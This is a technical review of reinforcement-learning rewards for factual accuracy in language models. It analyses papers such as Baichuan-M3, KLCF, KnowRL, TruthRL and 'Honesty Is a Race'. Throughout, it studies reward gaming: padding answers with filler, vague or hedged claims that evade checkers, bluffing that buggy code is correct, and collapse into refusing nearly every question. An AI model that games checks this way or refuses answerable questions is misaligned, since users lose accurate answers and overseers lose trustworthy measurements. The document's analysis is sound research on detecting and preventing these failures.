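The main model's win rate averaged 54.4% across six test sets, largely because of high rates on LongFact (65.2%) and the biographies (59.8%). On the other four, it ranged from 47.1% to 52.8%. It was lowest on Factory-Hard, where the measured gains were largest. Precision there rose from 22.2% to 54.8%, and the number of supported claims rose from 7.8 to 20.2. The model had no search tool, so the extra claims must have come from what it had already learned. The judge did not prefer the new answers more often than the old ones, which suggests that the extra claims were mostly not facts that the questions asked for.

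However, the judge's preferences are a poor guide to accuracy. Chen and colleagues also compared QwQ-32B, which reasons at length before answering, with Qwen 2.5 32B, its counterpart without such reasoning. QwQ's factual precision was 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen, yet GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers in 68.0% of comparisons. GPT-4o was prompted to judge how well an answer follows the instruction, so a win rate above 50% suggests that the trained model still answers the question in a way the judge prefers, but it is not independent evidence that the answer is true.

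Chen and colleagues did not check the factual gains by hand, which they attribute to the cost. They used different language models to extract and label claims in training and in testing, which reduces the risk that the trained model had only learned to exploit one checker. But both checkers followed the VeriScore procedure and relied on web search, so they could miss the same errors.

### Weighting the claims in a medical model

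Meta's relevance term leaves the error count unchanged and adds a separate reward for good answers. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report on a medical language model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes a change to the error count itself.

The company had trained the previous model, Baichuan-M2, mainly on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A language model judges which criteria an answer meets. Once Baichuan-M2 met the common criteria, it tended to add rarer clinical details to earn the remaining points, which increased the risk of errors. For the new model, the Baichuan team therefore combined the rubric score with a factual check. A checker extracts the claims from an answer, searches medical sources and labels each claim supported, refuted or uncertain.

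The simplest way to combine the two is to subtract the share of bad claims from the rubric score:

R = R_task − α × (hallucinated claims / all claims)

R_task is the rubric score, scaled from 0 to 1, and α sets the size of the penalty. *Baichuan-M3* names two ways a model could exploit this reward. In "redundancy-induced dilution", the model pads its answer with true statements of little value. In "penalty-induced conservatism", the model avoids the penalty by writing shorter or more cautious answers, and has less opportunity to learn complex reasoning.

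To counter dilution, the Baichuan team first convert every claim and every sentence of the answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They group claims with very similar vectors and count each group once, so a model gains nothing by rephrasing the same fact. Each remaining claim k then receives a weight w(k), equal to its highest similarity to any sentence in the answer. The factual score is

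R_fact = −Σ w(k) · e(k) / Σ w(k)

where e(k) is 1 if the claim is refuted or uncertain and 0 if it is supported. (The published formula also adds a small constant to the denominator.) The intention is that an error in a central diagnostic statement should cost more than an error in a marginal remark.

The weights do not measure whether a claim helps to answer the question, because the formula compares claims only with the answer's own sentences. This could favour filler. Suppose a biography of Glover Teixeira packs ten claims, three unsupported, into a few dense sentences. Each claim matches only part of its sentence, so assume each has a weight of 0.7. The penalty is then 0.30. If the model adds 20 different supported filler claims, each in its own short sentence, each will match its sentence almost exactly. With a weight of 0.95 for each filler claim, the penalty falls to 0.08, below the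 0.10 that a plain count would give. Grouping similar claims stops simple repetition, but varied filler could still dilute the errors.

### Delaying the penalty

To counter conservatism, the Baichuan team apply the factual penalty only to answers that already do well on the rubric. The total reward is

R = R_task + g · R_fact

where g rises along an S-shaped curve from about 0.007 at a rubric score of 0.75 to 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.993 at 0.95. False claims in a weak answer therefore cost almost nothing, while those in a strong answer count nearly in full. The idea is to let the model learn to reason about medical cases before it has to worry much about factual errors.

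Under this curve, a model that can't correct its errors can also earn a higher reward by meeting fewer rubric criteria. If 30% of an answer's claims, by weight, are refuted or uncertain, the answer earns about 0.75 when its rubric score is 0.75 but only 0.65 when its rubric score is 0.95. This happens only when the error share exceeds 8%. Without the factual training, 8.3% of the model's claims were refuted or uncertain on average, so the incentive would mainly have affected answers with more errors than usual.

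### What the Baichuan experiments found

The results look good on the paper's own measures. The model scored 66.2 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical questions and conversations, without the factual training and 65.1 with it. The share of refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45%, and the share of uncertain claims from 3.64% to 2.07%. GPT-5.2-High scored 63.3 on HealthBench, with 2.37% of its claims refuted and 2.78% uncertain.

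The final test used a stricter checker than training did. GPT-5 extracted the claims, and the checker searched for evidence afresh each time. To make training fast enough, the Baichuan team used a small model to extract claims, and it found only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 extracted from the same answers. They also stored earlier verdicts and reused them for claims with similar meanings, which eventually covered about 80% of lookups. *Baichuan-M3* acknowledges that this can confuse claims that differ only in a drug's dosage.

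The test still divided errors by the total number of claims, without the weights used in training, so padding could have lowered the measured error rates. *Baichuan-M3* doesn't report how many claims the answers contained before and after training. The HealthBench score barely changed, which shows that the answers still met most of the same criteria, but they could also have contained more filler.

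An ablation compared three training runs from the same checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of the model. With the rubric reward alone, the HealthBench score reached about 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the hallucination rate rose to 0.08. The simple penalty lowered the hallucination rate but also caused what the paper describes as a severe drop in the HealthBench score. With weighting and the delayed penalty together, the hallucination rate fell to about 0.035 and the HealthBench score stayed near 0.665. No run used weighting or the delayed penalty alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed to this result.

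*Baichuan-M3* plausibly attributes the lower HealthBench score under the simple penalty to conservatism, but without answer lengths or claim counts, the experiment shows only that the model became worse at the task. The evidence for dilution is even weaker. The simple penalty is the formula that should encourage it, but the paper does not report any padding in that run, so dilution remains a prediction there. The Meta ablation is better evidence that a reward based on factual precision can lead a model to pad its answers.

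The Baichuan team also probed the model's internal knowledge to check whether its claims matched what it had learned. After the factual training, the share of refuted claims that fully matched that knowledge rose to 44.9%, so more than half still differed from it at least partly. The team nevertheless concludes that most of the remaining hallucinations are "honest errors", in which the model repeats something false that it has learned.

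### Rewarding coverage of a checklist

Both methods start from the share of correct claims. KLCF, the Baidu method, adds a reward for the facts that an answer should include. Li and colleagues build a checklist of these facts for each question before training. They sample eight answers from the starting model, Qwen2.5-14B, extract the claims and check them against a 2025 copy of Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and unimportant facts, which leaves an average of about 11 items per question.

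During training, a language model compares each answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing. The recall reward is the share of all items that are consistent, and the precision reward is the same share with missing items excluded. A third reward, for truthfulness, covers everything else in the answer. Another language model estimates how likely each of these other claims is to be true, and the reward is the average of those estimates. In the main version, recall and precision each get a quarter of the weight and truthfulness gets half.

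Li and colleagues trained versions with different rewards and compared them with the starting model. Results on two of their four test sets were:

| Reward | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.435 | 0.661 | 0.685 | 0.614 | – |
| FActScore only | 0.473 | 0.532 | 0.690 | 0.634 | 54.7% |
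| Truthfulness only | 0.724 | 0.369 | 0.793 | 0.633 | 36.8% |
| Checklist only | 0.424 | 0.678 | 0.672 | 0.729 | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.552 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.776 | 94.6% |

The truthfulness reward is an unsmoothed estimate of factual precision. On LongWiki, it raised precision by 29 points but lowered recall from 0.661 to 0.369, so the answers contained far fewer supported facts, as the Meta paper had warned. On LongFact, recall rose slightly. The FActScore reward also lowered recall on LongWiki and raised it slightly on LongFact, but the changes were smaller. Li and colleagues write that FActScore rewards consistently sacrifice recall for precision and encourage a "less-is-better" strategy, but their figures support this only for some kinds of questions.

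Training on the checklist alone made answers more complete, but precision fell slightly below the starting model's on both sets, much as Ryu and colleagues found when they rewarded coverage without checking the rest of the answer. Training on the combined reward improved all four measures over the starting model. Precision was lower than with the truthfulness reward alone, but the answers kept far more of the supported facts.

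The checklist also limits what a model can gain by padding. Unimportant facts are removed from the list, so it probably won't include the statement that Teixeira is a human being, and a claim that isn't on the list earns no recall. Such a claim can still raise the truthfulness reward. If the estimates match each claim's actual chance of being true, adding 20 filler claims to the ten-claim Teixeira answer raises the average estimate from 0.734 to 0.905 and the total reward by about 0.085. A separate reward for general quality may discourage such padding, and a length penalty applies to answers longer than 850 tokens. During training, the model's output grew from about 100 tokens to about 700, so most answers were probably too short to incur the penalty.

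The checklist is also limited to facts that the starting model produced in its eight attempts, so the model earns no recall for any other relevant fact. Li and colleagues accept this because they want the model to state more reliably what it already knows, and they suggest adding outside sources where new knowledge is needed.

The method is faster than checking claims by search. After about 20 hours of preparation, calculating the rewards took about 127 seconds per training step, against 1,056 seconds for FActScore. But the method is a less reliable check on truth. The model that estimates truthfulness was right 83.5% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of true and false claims. The gains carried over to final tests that checked claims against retrieved documents, so the trained model had not merely learned to exploit the estimating model's mistakes.

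The win rates of over 90% for KLCF cannot be compared with Meta's because Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rank answers by both factuality and comprehensiveness. Their model trained on the checklist alone won 95.0% of comparisons even though its precision was lower than the starting model's. The choice of judge may also explain why the two studies disagree about rewarding detail. In separate runs that started from a fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues added a reward for the number of claims to the FActScore reward, and the LongFact win rate rose from 29.6% to 70.3%. When Meta added the detail term to the precision reward, the average win rate fell from 43.5% to 36.9%. A judge that ranks answers partly by comprehensiveness may place the longer one higher even when its extra facts do little to answer the question.

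## When does a model learn to refuse, and when to guess?

On short questions with a single known answer, the easiest way to avoid errors is to say "I don't know" every time. Some training runs produce a model that does this, and others produce one that guesses at everything. The outcome depends largely on the rewards for right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and on how many of the questions the model can answer.

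### A reward for refusing

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The reward is the sum of three scores. The correctness score is +2 for a right answer, +1 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. The format score is +1 or −1, and the factual score is the share of claims in the chain of thought that an external knowledge source supports.

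If only correctness is rewarded, refusing has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below two thirds. The factual part of the reward can shift this threshold. If the reasoning behind an attempt scores 0.3 higher than the reasoning behind a refusal, the threshold drops to 0.57.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on a tenth of its training questions and a 10% chance on the rest. It earns an average of −0.46 per question if it answers everything and 1 if it refuses everything. Answering only the questions it is likely to get right would earn 1.07, which is only slightly better than refusing everything and much harder to learn, because the model would have to tell the two kinds of question apart.

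The published results show a large rise in refusals. Ren and colleagues tested one of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 300 questions from SimpleQA. Wrong answers fell from 78.0% to 57.7%, refusals rose from 20.3% to 40.7%, and the number of correct answers stayed at five. The other model, Skywork-OR1-7B-Preview, went from seven correct answers to six.

The SimpleQA figures are too small to settle whether the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, as Ren and colleagues conclude they did. The DeepSeek model made 239 attempts before training and 178 afterwards. If it had replaced 61 attempts with refusals at random, it would still have kept all five correct answers about 23% of the time.

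The refusals also came mainly from the reward for refusing, and much less from the fact-checking that gives the method its name. A version trained without the factual part of the reward refused 37.3% of the SimpleQA questions. A version trained with the factual part but without the correctness part refused 17.3%, fewer than the untrained model.

### Refusal collapse

When Amatya and colleagues re-ran KnowRL, several of the runs ended with the model refusing almost everything. The published recipe starts with a "cold start", in which the model learns from example answers by ordinary supervised training before reinforcement learning begins. The released code also sets a learning rate (the size of each update) ten times the one in the paper. Refusals, as a percentage of responses in each fifth of training, developed as follows:

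| Run | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, paper's learning rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No cold start, paper's learning rate | 7.2 | 14.2 | 33.7 | 93.1 | 96.8 |
| The same, with a repaired fact check | 7.4 | 15.2 | 82.2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Cold start, released learning rate | 0.9 | 15.7 | 85.2 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| No cold start, released learning rate | 65.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

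The repair in the third row fixed a formatting error. That error had hidden part of the reasoning from the fact check, which left two fifths of responses with no claims to check. The model still collapsed after the repair, so the error was not the cause.

Only the first run avoided collapse, probably because it rarely refused. In one test, the cold start cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% of 300 questions. At the 0.2% refusal rate during training, only about 1.6% of groups of eight sampled answers would contain a refusal, so training had few refusals to reinforce. That model had not learned when to refuse. The collapsed models' strategy was better for reward, since a correctly formatted refusal earns at least 2 under the published formula, while the first run's average reward settled near −0.64.

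The checkpoint that the KnowRL team released shows how such a change can look like progress. On 500 SimpleQA questions, Amatya and colleagues measured an accuracy of 2.00% for the starting model and 5.71% for the checkpoint, a gain close to the published one. But this accuracy counts only the questions a model attempts. The checkpoint refused 93.0% of the questions, up from 10.2%. Its accuracy rose even though its correct answers fell from nine to two, because its attempts fell from 449 to 35.

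### Why a collapse can persist

Once a model refuses every question, GRPO cannot train it to answer again. If all eight answers in a group are refusals with the same reward, every advantage is zero and the update reinforces nothing. At a 98% refusal rate, about 85% of groups of eight consist only of refusals. Most of the rest contain one attempt and seven refusals. If that attempt is wrong, it scores below the refusals, and the update makes refusing even more likely.

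Refusals in KnowRL can earn slightly different factual rewards, and the algorithm magnifies small differences when it divides by the spread of the group's scores. The resulting updates favour one refusal over another, but they provide no evidence that answering would earn a higher reward. The KL penalty pulls the model back towards the reference model, but Ren and colleagues gave it a weight of only 0.001.

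A model also learns to refuse faster than it learns new facts. Wang and colleagues, who give a reward of 0.1 for a refusal and 1 for a correct short answer, tracked a 7-billion-parameter model on the trivia set TriviaQA. Its share of wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its accuracy barely changed. Accuracy rose noticeably only after the share of wrong answers had levelled off.

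Even a small reward for refusing can produce near-total refusal when the questions are hard enough, as it did with another model, Qwen3-4B. In the version trained without checks on its reasoning, wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 70.6% to 5.0%, and correct answers fell from 2.7% to 0.7%. The other 94.3% were presumably refusals, apart from any badly formatted answers. Before training, the model was right in only 3.7% of its attempts, well under the 10% above which answering earns more reward on average than refusing. On TriviaQA, where its accuracy before training was 33.7%, the trained model left 40% of questions unanswered and its accuracy rose to 41.2%.

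On SimpleQA, the trained model received an average reward of 0.101 per question, counting unanswered questions as refusals. This is barely more than the 0.100 that a model would have received by refusing every question.

### TruthRL and the three-valued reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being correct is above one half. (This is a different Wei from the one who introduced SimpleQA.) They compared it with a two-valued reward that gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

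In a group of two answers, one wrong and one "I don't know", the two-valued reward gives both −1, so the update treats them alike. The three-valued reward gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0, so the abstention gets a positive advantage. If the other answer is correct instead of wrong, the abstention still scores 0 but falls below the group average, and the update makes it less likely. Training runs followed this pattern, with abstentions growing more common in groups without a correct answer and rarer in groups with one.

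The models trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions. The following results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG's test questions, with retrieved documents to read. Wei and colleagues report correct and wrong answers, and the share declined is the remainder:

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Supervised, on the right answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0.0% |
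| R-Tuning | 48.4% | 33.1% | 18.5% |
| RLKF | 49.5% | 30.6% | 19.9% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

R-Tuning is a supervised method that samples the model 256 times on each training question. If none of the answers is right, it replaces the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know". RLKF is an earlier reinforcement learning method for teaching models to reject questions they can't answer.

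TruthRL made less than half as many errors as the untrained model and still answered more questions correctly. Per 100 questions, it gave 3.7 fewer correct answers and about 20 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with the two-valued reward, and it abstained on 24. If the two models otherwise knew the same things, about one in six of those abstentions replaced a correct answer, and most fell on questions where answering would have lost reward.

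The results were similar on MuSiQue, a set of harder questions that take several steps to answer. The model trained with TruthRL declined 69.1% of them and answered 15.0% correctly. The model trained with the two-valued reward answered 26.1% correctly and 73.7% incorrectly. On a set of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model declined 84.5% and got the rest wrong.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. The table gives the threshold that each value implies, followed by the results on CRAG:

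| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The model refused more often as the threshold rose, as the rule predicts, but the added refusals increasingly replaced correct answers. Raising the reward for refusing from −0.5 to 0 added 8.6 refusals per 100 questions and lost 1.1 correct answers. Raising it to +0.5 added another 9.7 refusals and lost another 6.1 correct answers, so most of those refusals replaced an answer that would have been right.

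The TruthRL paper concludes that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but its main score uses the same weights as that reward: correct answers minus wrong ones, with abstentions counted as 0. If each abstention were worth half a point, the model trained at +0.5 would beat the one trained at 0, by 51.6 to 49.2. The right reward depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

The questions probably mattered as much as the zero reward for refusing in keeping TruthRL from collapsing. With documents to read, Llama was already right in 53% of its attempts, slightly above the threshold of one half. Ren and colleagues also trained their DeepSeek model with TruthRL's reward, and it ended with 37.7% refusals and four correct answers out of 300 on SimpleQA, much like KnowRL. When a model almost never gets the questions right, refusing has a higher expected reward than guessing, whether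 the threshold is one half or two thirds.

### When only correct answers pay

A reward that scores refusals and errors the same gives a model reason to guess every time. In the TruthRL experiments with this two-valued reward and no retrieved documents, Llama's correct answers rose from 32.1% to 36.7%, averaged over four test sets, but its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 63.3% because it had stopped abstaining.

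Ren and colleagues saw the same change during a run. When they lowered the reward for refusing from +1 to −1, refusals first rose and then fell sharply as wrong answers climbed. On a Chinese version of SimpleQA, the final model refused 8.7% of questions, down from 25.7% before training, and got 84.3% wrong.

Much of the training for reasoning models uses rewards of this sort, with 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) compared six pairs of models, each made up of an ordinary model and a counterpart trained to reason at length. The reasoning models had markedly higher hallucination rates on three tests of factual accuracy. Li and Ng then read 200 questions from one of the tests, HaluEval, that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, did not. They traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

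These comparisons can't isolate the effect of the reward. Four of the six reasoning models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs and had no large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Also, in HaluEval a model judges which of two answers is correct, so a higher error rate there does not mean that the model has become less willing to say "I don't know". The TruthRL runs, which change only the reward, are better evidence that rewarding accuracy alone teaches guessing.

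Li and Ng also analyze the 1-or-0 reward theoretically. When a model's probability p of being right is small, most sampled answers produce no update, and the occasional correct one produces a large update. The variance of the update, divided by the square of its average, is (1 − p)/p, or 99 when p is 0.01. To find correct answers, the model has to keep trying varied ones, many of them false. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time always scores zero, so its update is also zero and it is stuck with a confident error. A collapsed model is stuck with refusals for the same reason.

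Li and Ng's remedy is to check each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence and score it +1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. If an answer scores above its group's average but contains a contradicted sentence, the update reverses sign for that sentence and makes it less likely. They report fewer hallucinations and better results in mathematics with this method. But the reward for the final answer is still 1 or 0, so declining to answer earns no more than a wrong guess.

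### Predicting which habit wins

The threshold rule identifies the response with the highest expected reward at a given moment. But training changes the model's chance of being right, so the best response can change during a run. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tried to predict where a run ends from measurements made before it starts.

In one of their settings, a model has to say whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can verify. No test can prove a function correct, so the model gets a fixed reward b for answering "correct", without any check. The reward for a bug report is r if it is verified and zero if it fails. On a buggy function, the model therefore always gets b for wrongly answering "correct", while reporting a bug gets it pr on average, where p is the chance that its input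 makes the function fail.

Take a GRPO group of n answers to a buggy function, of which k are bluffs. The average advantages are

A(bluff) = (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

A(attempt) = k/n × (pr − b)

Every mixed group therefore favours honest attempts if pr/b is above 1 and bluffs if it is below 1. The basic prediction is that honesty persists only when pr/b is above 1.

"I don't know" fits the same scheme, as the response with a certain reward. Adding 1 to each of KnowRL's correctness values gives 2 for a refusal, 3 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ratio of the expected reward for answering to the reward for refusing is then 3p/2, which exceeds 1 when p is above 2/3, the threshold derived earlier.

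Bottman and Oblomkov tested the prediction in seven conditions. Two used code models, and four used small logic puzzles written in the language Datalog, where the model decided whether a statement followed from given facts and rules. The seventh used school mathematics problems and rewarded abstention. A run counted as collapsed if the model gave the honest response on at most 20% of the test items where bluffing or refusing was possible, and as a survivor if it did so on at least 60% of them.

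No run with a ratio above 1 had collapsed by the end of training. Below 1, the prediction was less reliable. In the mathematics condition, where 70% of the starting model's answers were correct, two runs with a ratio of 0.78 (a penalty of about 9 points for a wrong answer) collapsed into claiming ignorance, but one at 0.94 (a penalty of about 3 points) kept answering. For code, the tests located the threshold only roughly. The runs at 0.95 collapsed, those at 2.00 survived, and those at 1.25 were still recovering from an early fall when training ended.

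#### Why some runs recover

A run below the threshold need not fail, because the model gets better at the task as it trains. If p rises fast enough, the ratio passes 1 while the model is still making attempts, and honesty recovers. If the model stops making attempts first, it has none left to improve.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the explanation with a control they call the lottery. It rewards each attempt at random, with a probability equal to the starting model's success rate, so the expected reward is the same as with the real checker at first, but better attempts don't increase it. On one of the Datalog tasks, at a ratio of 0.95, all four models trained with the real checker fell to between 6% and 48% honest and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. Across nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the runs with the real checker avoided collapse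 and two were undecided, while every lottery run collapsed.

They also recorded one prediction in advance. For a harder Datalog task at 0.92, a simple model of the race gave each checked run a 4% to 13% chance of recovering within 160 steps. None of the three recovered, though they ended 20% to 47% honest, while the lottery runs reached at most 0.2%. Three runs are a small sample, but they also correctly predicted that the checked runs would stay above the lottery runs.

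#### Correct programs complicate the rule

Half the functions in the code task are correct, so training on them makes the answer "correct" more likely on buggy functions too. Bottman and Oblomkov add a term, κ, for this pull. A training step then increases honesty only if pr/b exceeds 1 + κ, where p is weighted towards the functions on which the model still gives both answers. κ shrinks as the model settles on the right answer for correct functions. Runs just above the basic threshold therefore shift towards bluffing before they recover, and on code honesty falls nearly to zero before recovering.

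A larger reward for the honest answer helped up to a point, but too large a reward led the two code models to report bugs in functions that had none. At a ratio of 3, they called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they stayed close to their starting levels.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous ratio and lowering it once the model has improved. One Datalog run used a ratio of 3.0 for 100 steps, then 0.95 for another 100. The model stayed at least 89% honest after the change, without the deep fall seen in the runs that started at 0.95.

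The reward changed the collapsed Datalog models' outputs much more than their ability to tell true cases from false ones. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect whether a statement follows from the rules. In ten collapsed models, the same probe still ranked a random true case above a random false one 92% to 99% of the time.

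These experiments used models of at most a few billion parameters and mostly artificial tasks. They also left out GRPO's usual division by the spread of the group's scores, which KnowRL and TruthRL both include. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that this division would move the threshold, so two thirds and one half only approximate where KnowRL and TruthRL switch from answering to refusing.

### Telling useful abstention from over-refusal

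A lower error rate can't distinguish a model that declines the right questions from one that declines them all. The KnowRL checkpoint showed that accuracy over attempted questions can't either. The difference is visible when a report gives the shares of all questions that the model answered correctly, answered wrongly and declined. For that checkpoint, correct answers fell from 1.8% to 0.4% of all questions, wrong answers fell from 88.0% to 6.6%, and declined questions rose from 10.2% to 93.0%.

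Tests made up only of unanswerable questions can't show whether a model has learned when to refuse, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. After training by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B correctly refused 93.4% of the unanswerable questions in one set, up from 53.9%. But it then answered few SimpleQA questions, so the increase may not reflect better judgement. They also found that refusal can depend on the wording of the prompt. They trained a model on a set of prompts, half of which included an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. When they left the instruction out of every test prompt, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero.

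Questions the model could answer before training are more revealing. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on GSM8K, the same kind of school mathematics problems that Bottman and Oblomkov used. Before training, the Llama model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning, it declined 91.3% and solved only 2.4%. After TruthRL, it declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%.

A direct measure would be the false refusal rate, the share of answerable questions that a model declines. Ren and colleagues leave this to future work because it is hard to establish exactly what a model knows. Repeated sampling gives an estimate, but it depends on how often the model must be right for a question to count as answerable. The TruthRL paper samples 256 answers and treats a question as beyond the model's knowledge only if all of them are wrong. A question the model gets right three times in 256 would therefore count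 as answerable, even though refusing it is sensible under every reward described here that scores a refusal above an error.

It makes more sense to estimate p for each question and count a refusal as excessive only when p is above the reward's threshold. The estimate also has to be updated during training. Wei and colleagues tried paying +1 for abstaining on questions they had marked as unknown using 256 samples. On CRAG, this lowered TruthRL's score from 37.2 to 32.7. They attribute the drop to fixing the marks before training, while what the model could answer kept changing.

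## Does the reward push models towards statements that cannot be checked?

A model can also avoid errors in a way that is harder to count than refusals. It can write a full-length answer with few sentences precise enough to fail a check, by being vague, hedging, or offering opinions and advice instead of facts. True claims can also be uncheckable if the checker has no access to evidence for them.

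### One sentence, rewritten three ways

The sentence "Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2020" matches Wikipedia, but a model unsure of the date could write something safer. The last column of the table applies VeriScore's extraction instructions, in which Song and colleagues exclude hypotheticals, opinions and advice.

| Version | Sentence | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2020. | Extracted, and supported only if the date matches |
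| Vague | Teixeira became an American citizen at an important stage of his career. | Extracted as "Teixeira became an American citizen", and supported |
| Hedged | Teixeira may have become an American citizen in November 2020. | Unclear: skipped, or extracted with or without "may have" |
| Opinion | Teixeira deserved to become an American citizen. | Skipped as "No verifiable claim" |

The vague version still counts as a supported claim, and it has no date that could be wrong. But vagueness does not always help. Song and colleagues list extracted claims that failed because they were too vague or too broad to verify, such as one that Germany "is maintaining its competitive edge". A vague sentence is safest when its main claim is well documented, or when it has so little content that the extractor skips it.

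The instructions do not mention "may", so the hedged version could be treated differently from case to case. Even people disagree about such words. Three annotators checked a claim about traits that parents "can" choose for a child. Two called it supported, and the third called it inconclusive because the search results only described what parents "could" choose. VeriScore's smaller open extractor also sometimes drops words. It shortened a claim about "summarily laying off workers" to one about laying off workers, and dropping a "may" in the same way would turn a doubtful claim into a flat assertion.

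A true claim can be labelled unsupported if the evidence for it isn't accessible. Suppose the model correctly names the official who led Teixeira's citizenship ceremony. The extractor would keep the claim without rewriting it, but the search would probably find nothing, and the checker would then label the claim unsupported.

### Why a less specific claim scores better

A vaguer claim that follows from a precise one is at least as likely to be true. For example, the claim that Teixeira became a citizen during his fighting career is true if he became one in November 2020, but it would also be true for many other dates.

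In the earlier ten-claim biography, three claims have only a 0.40 chance of being supported. If the model makes those three vaguer and raises the chance for each to 0.98, the expected number of false claims falls from 2.66 to 0.92, and factual precision rises from 0.734 to 0.908. Leaving the three claims out would raise precision only to 0.877. Vagueness also scores higher than omission on smoothed precision (0.825 against 0.768) and on the net score with a penalty of two points per error (7.24 against 4.42). Of the rules considered earlier that reward an answer for being correct, only all-or-nothing scoring gives omission a higher score, and the difference is slight.

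An extra reward for detail does not correct this. The Meta team's reward includes a detail term, which *Only Say What You Know* (2026) explains as protection against degenerate answers, such as overly short ones. But the term gives the vague phrase "during his fighting career" as much credit as the date "in November 2020".

Some methods make claims vaguer on purpose. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (2025) describes a method that rewrites uncertain claims as less specific ones, which improved factuality on two sets of short questions. In *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026), raising a confidence threshold gives answers with less detail and fewer errors. A designer using these methods decides how much detail to give up, whereas a reward based on the error rate doesn't limit how much detail the model drops.

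*Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) describes a similar method and warns that it could make weak systems appear trustworthy "through vagueness alone". The paper therefore recommends reporting how specific the answers remain, as well as the share of claims that the evidence supports.

### Leaving claims out or counting them as errors

A reward designer has to decide how to treat statements the checker can't confirm or refute. VeriScore leaves opinions and other unverifiable text out of the total. Otherwise a model could be penalized for an explanatory comparison, such as "Betacyanin is like a superhero cape", as if it were a false claim.

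The exclusion also means that replacing the three doubtful claims about Teixeira with opinions has the same effect on factual precision as deleting them. But replacing them keeps the answer as long as before, so a reader may not notice that anything is missing.

Counting every unconfirmed claim as an error removes this advantage for any statement that the extractor keeps, but it penalises obscure truths. Let p be the chance that a claim is true and e the chance that the checker finds evidence for it if it is true. If the checker never supports a false claim, the chance of a "supported" label is p × e. With a penalty of c points per error, stating the claim raises the expected score only if

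p × e > c/(1 + c).

With c = 2, the product must exceed two thirds. A claim whose evidence the checker finds only half the time can't reach that level, even if the model is certain of it. The model would lose half a point on average by stating it.

More searching seldom settles an inconclusive claim. Song and colleagues randomly chose 15 claims that their annotators had found inconclusive and investigated them by hand. Reading the full web pages confirmed one, that Google maintains the software framework Angular. Two were too vague to verify, including one about unnamed archaeologists who found Roman weapons on a hot afternoon. Further searching found weak evidence against one of the remaining 12 and settled none of the other 11.

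The checker can also miss evidence that is worded differently from the claim. VeriScore marked as unsupported a claim that railways place extra locomotives along a long train to spread the pulling force. One of the search results described this practice, but called the locomotives "DPUs", for distributed power units.

Evans and colleagues foresaw a harder version of this problem, in which an AI system has more knowledge of a subject than its evaluators. Penalising claims that the evaluators can't verify would deprive users of that knowledge, but assuming that such claims are correct would let the system state falsehoods without penalty.

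### The value of an "uncertain" label

A third label between "supported" and "refuted" lets the checker record that it doesn't know, but the reward still has to assign the label a value. Suppose a supported claim earns 1, a refuted claim −1 and an uncertain one u. A statement that the checker is sure to find uncertain then works like a refusal in the middle of an answer. By the rule for short questions, a precise claim that the checker will either support, with probability p, or refute is the better choice only if

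p > (1 + u)/2.

If the reward for an uncheckable statement is u = 0, the model gains by substituting one for any claim that is more likely false than true. With u = −0.5, it gains only when the claim has less than a 25% chance of being true, and with u = −1 it never gains. Lowering u discourages this evasion, but it equally reduces the reward for every true statement that is too obscure to check.

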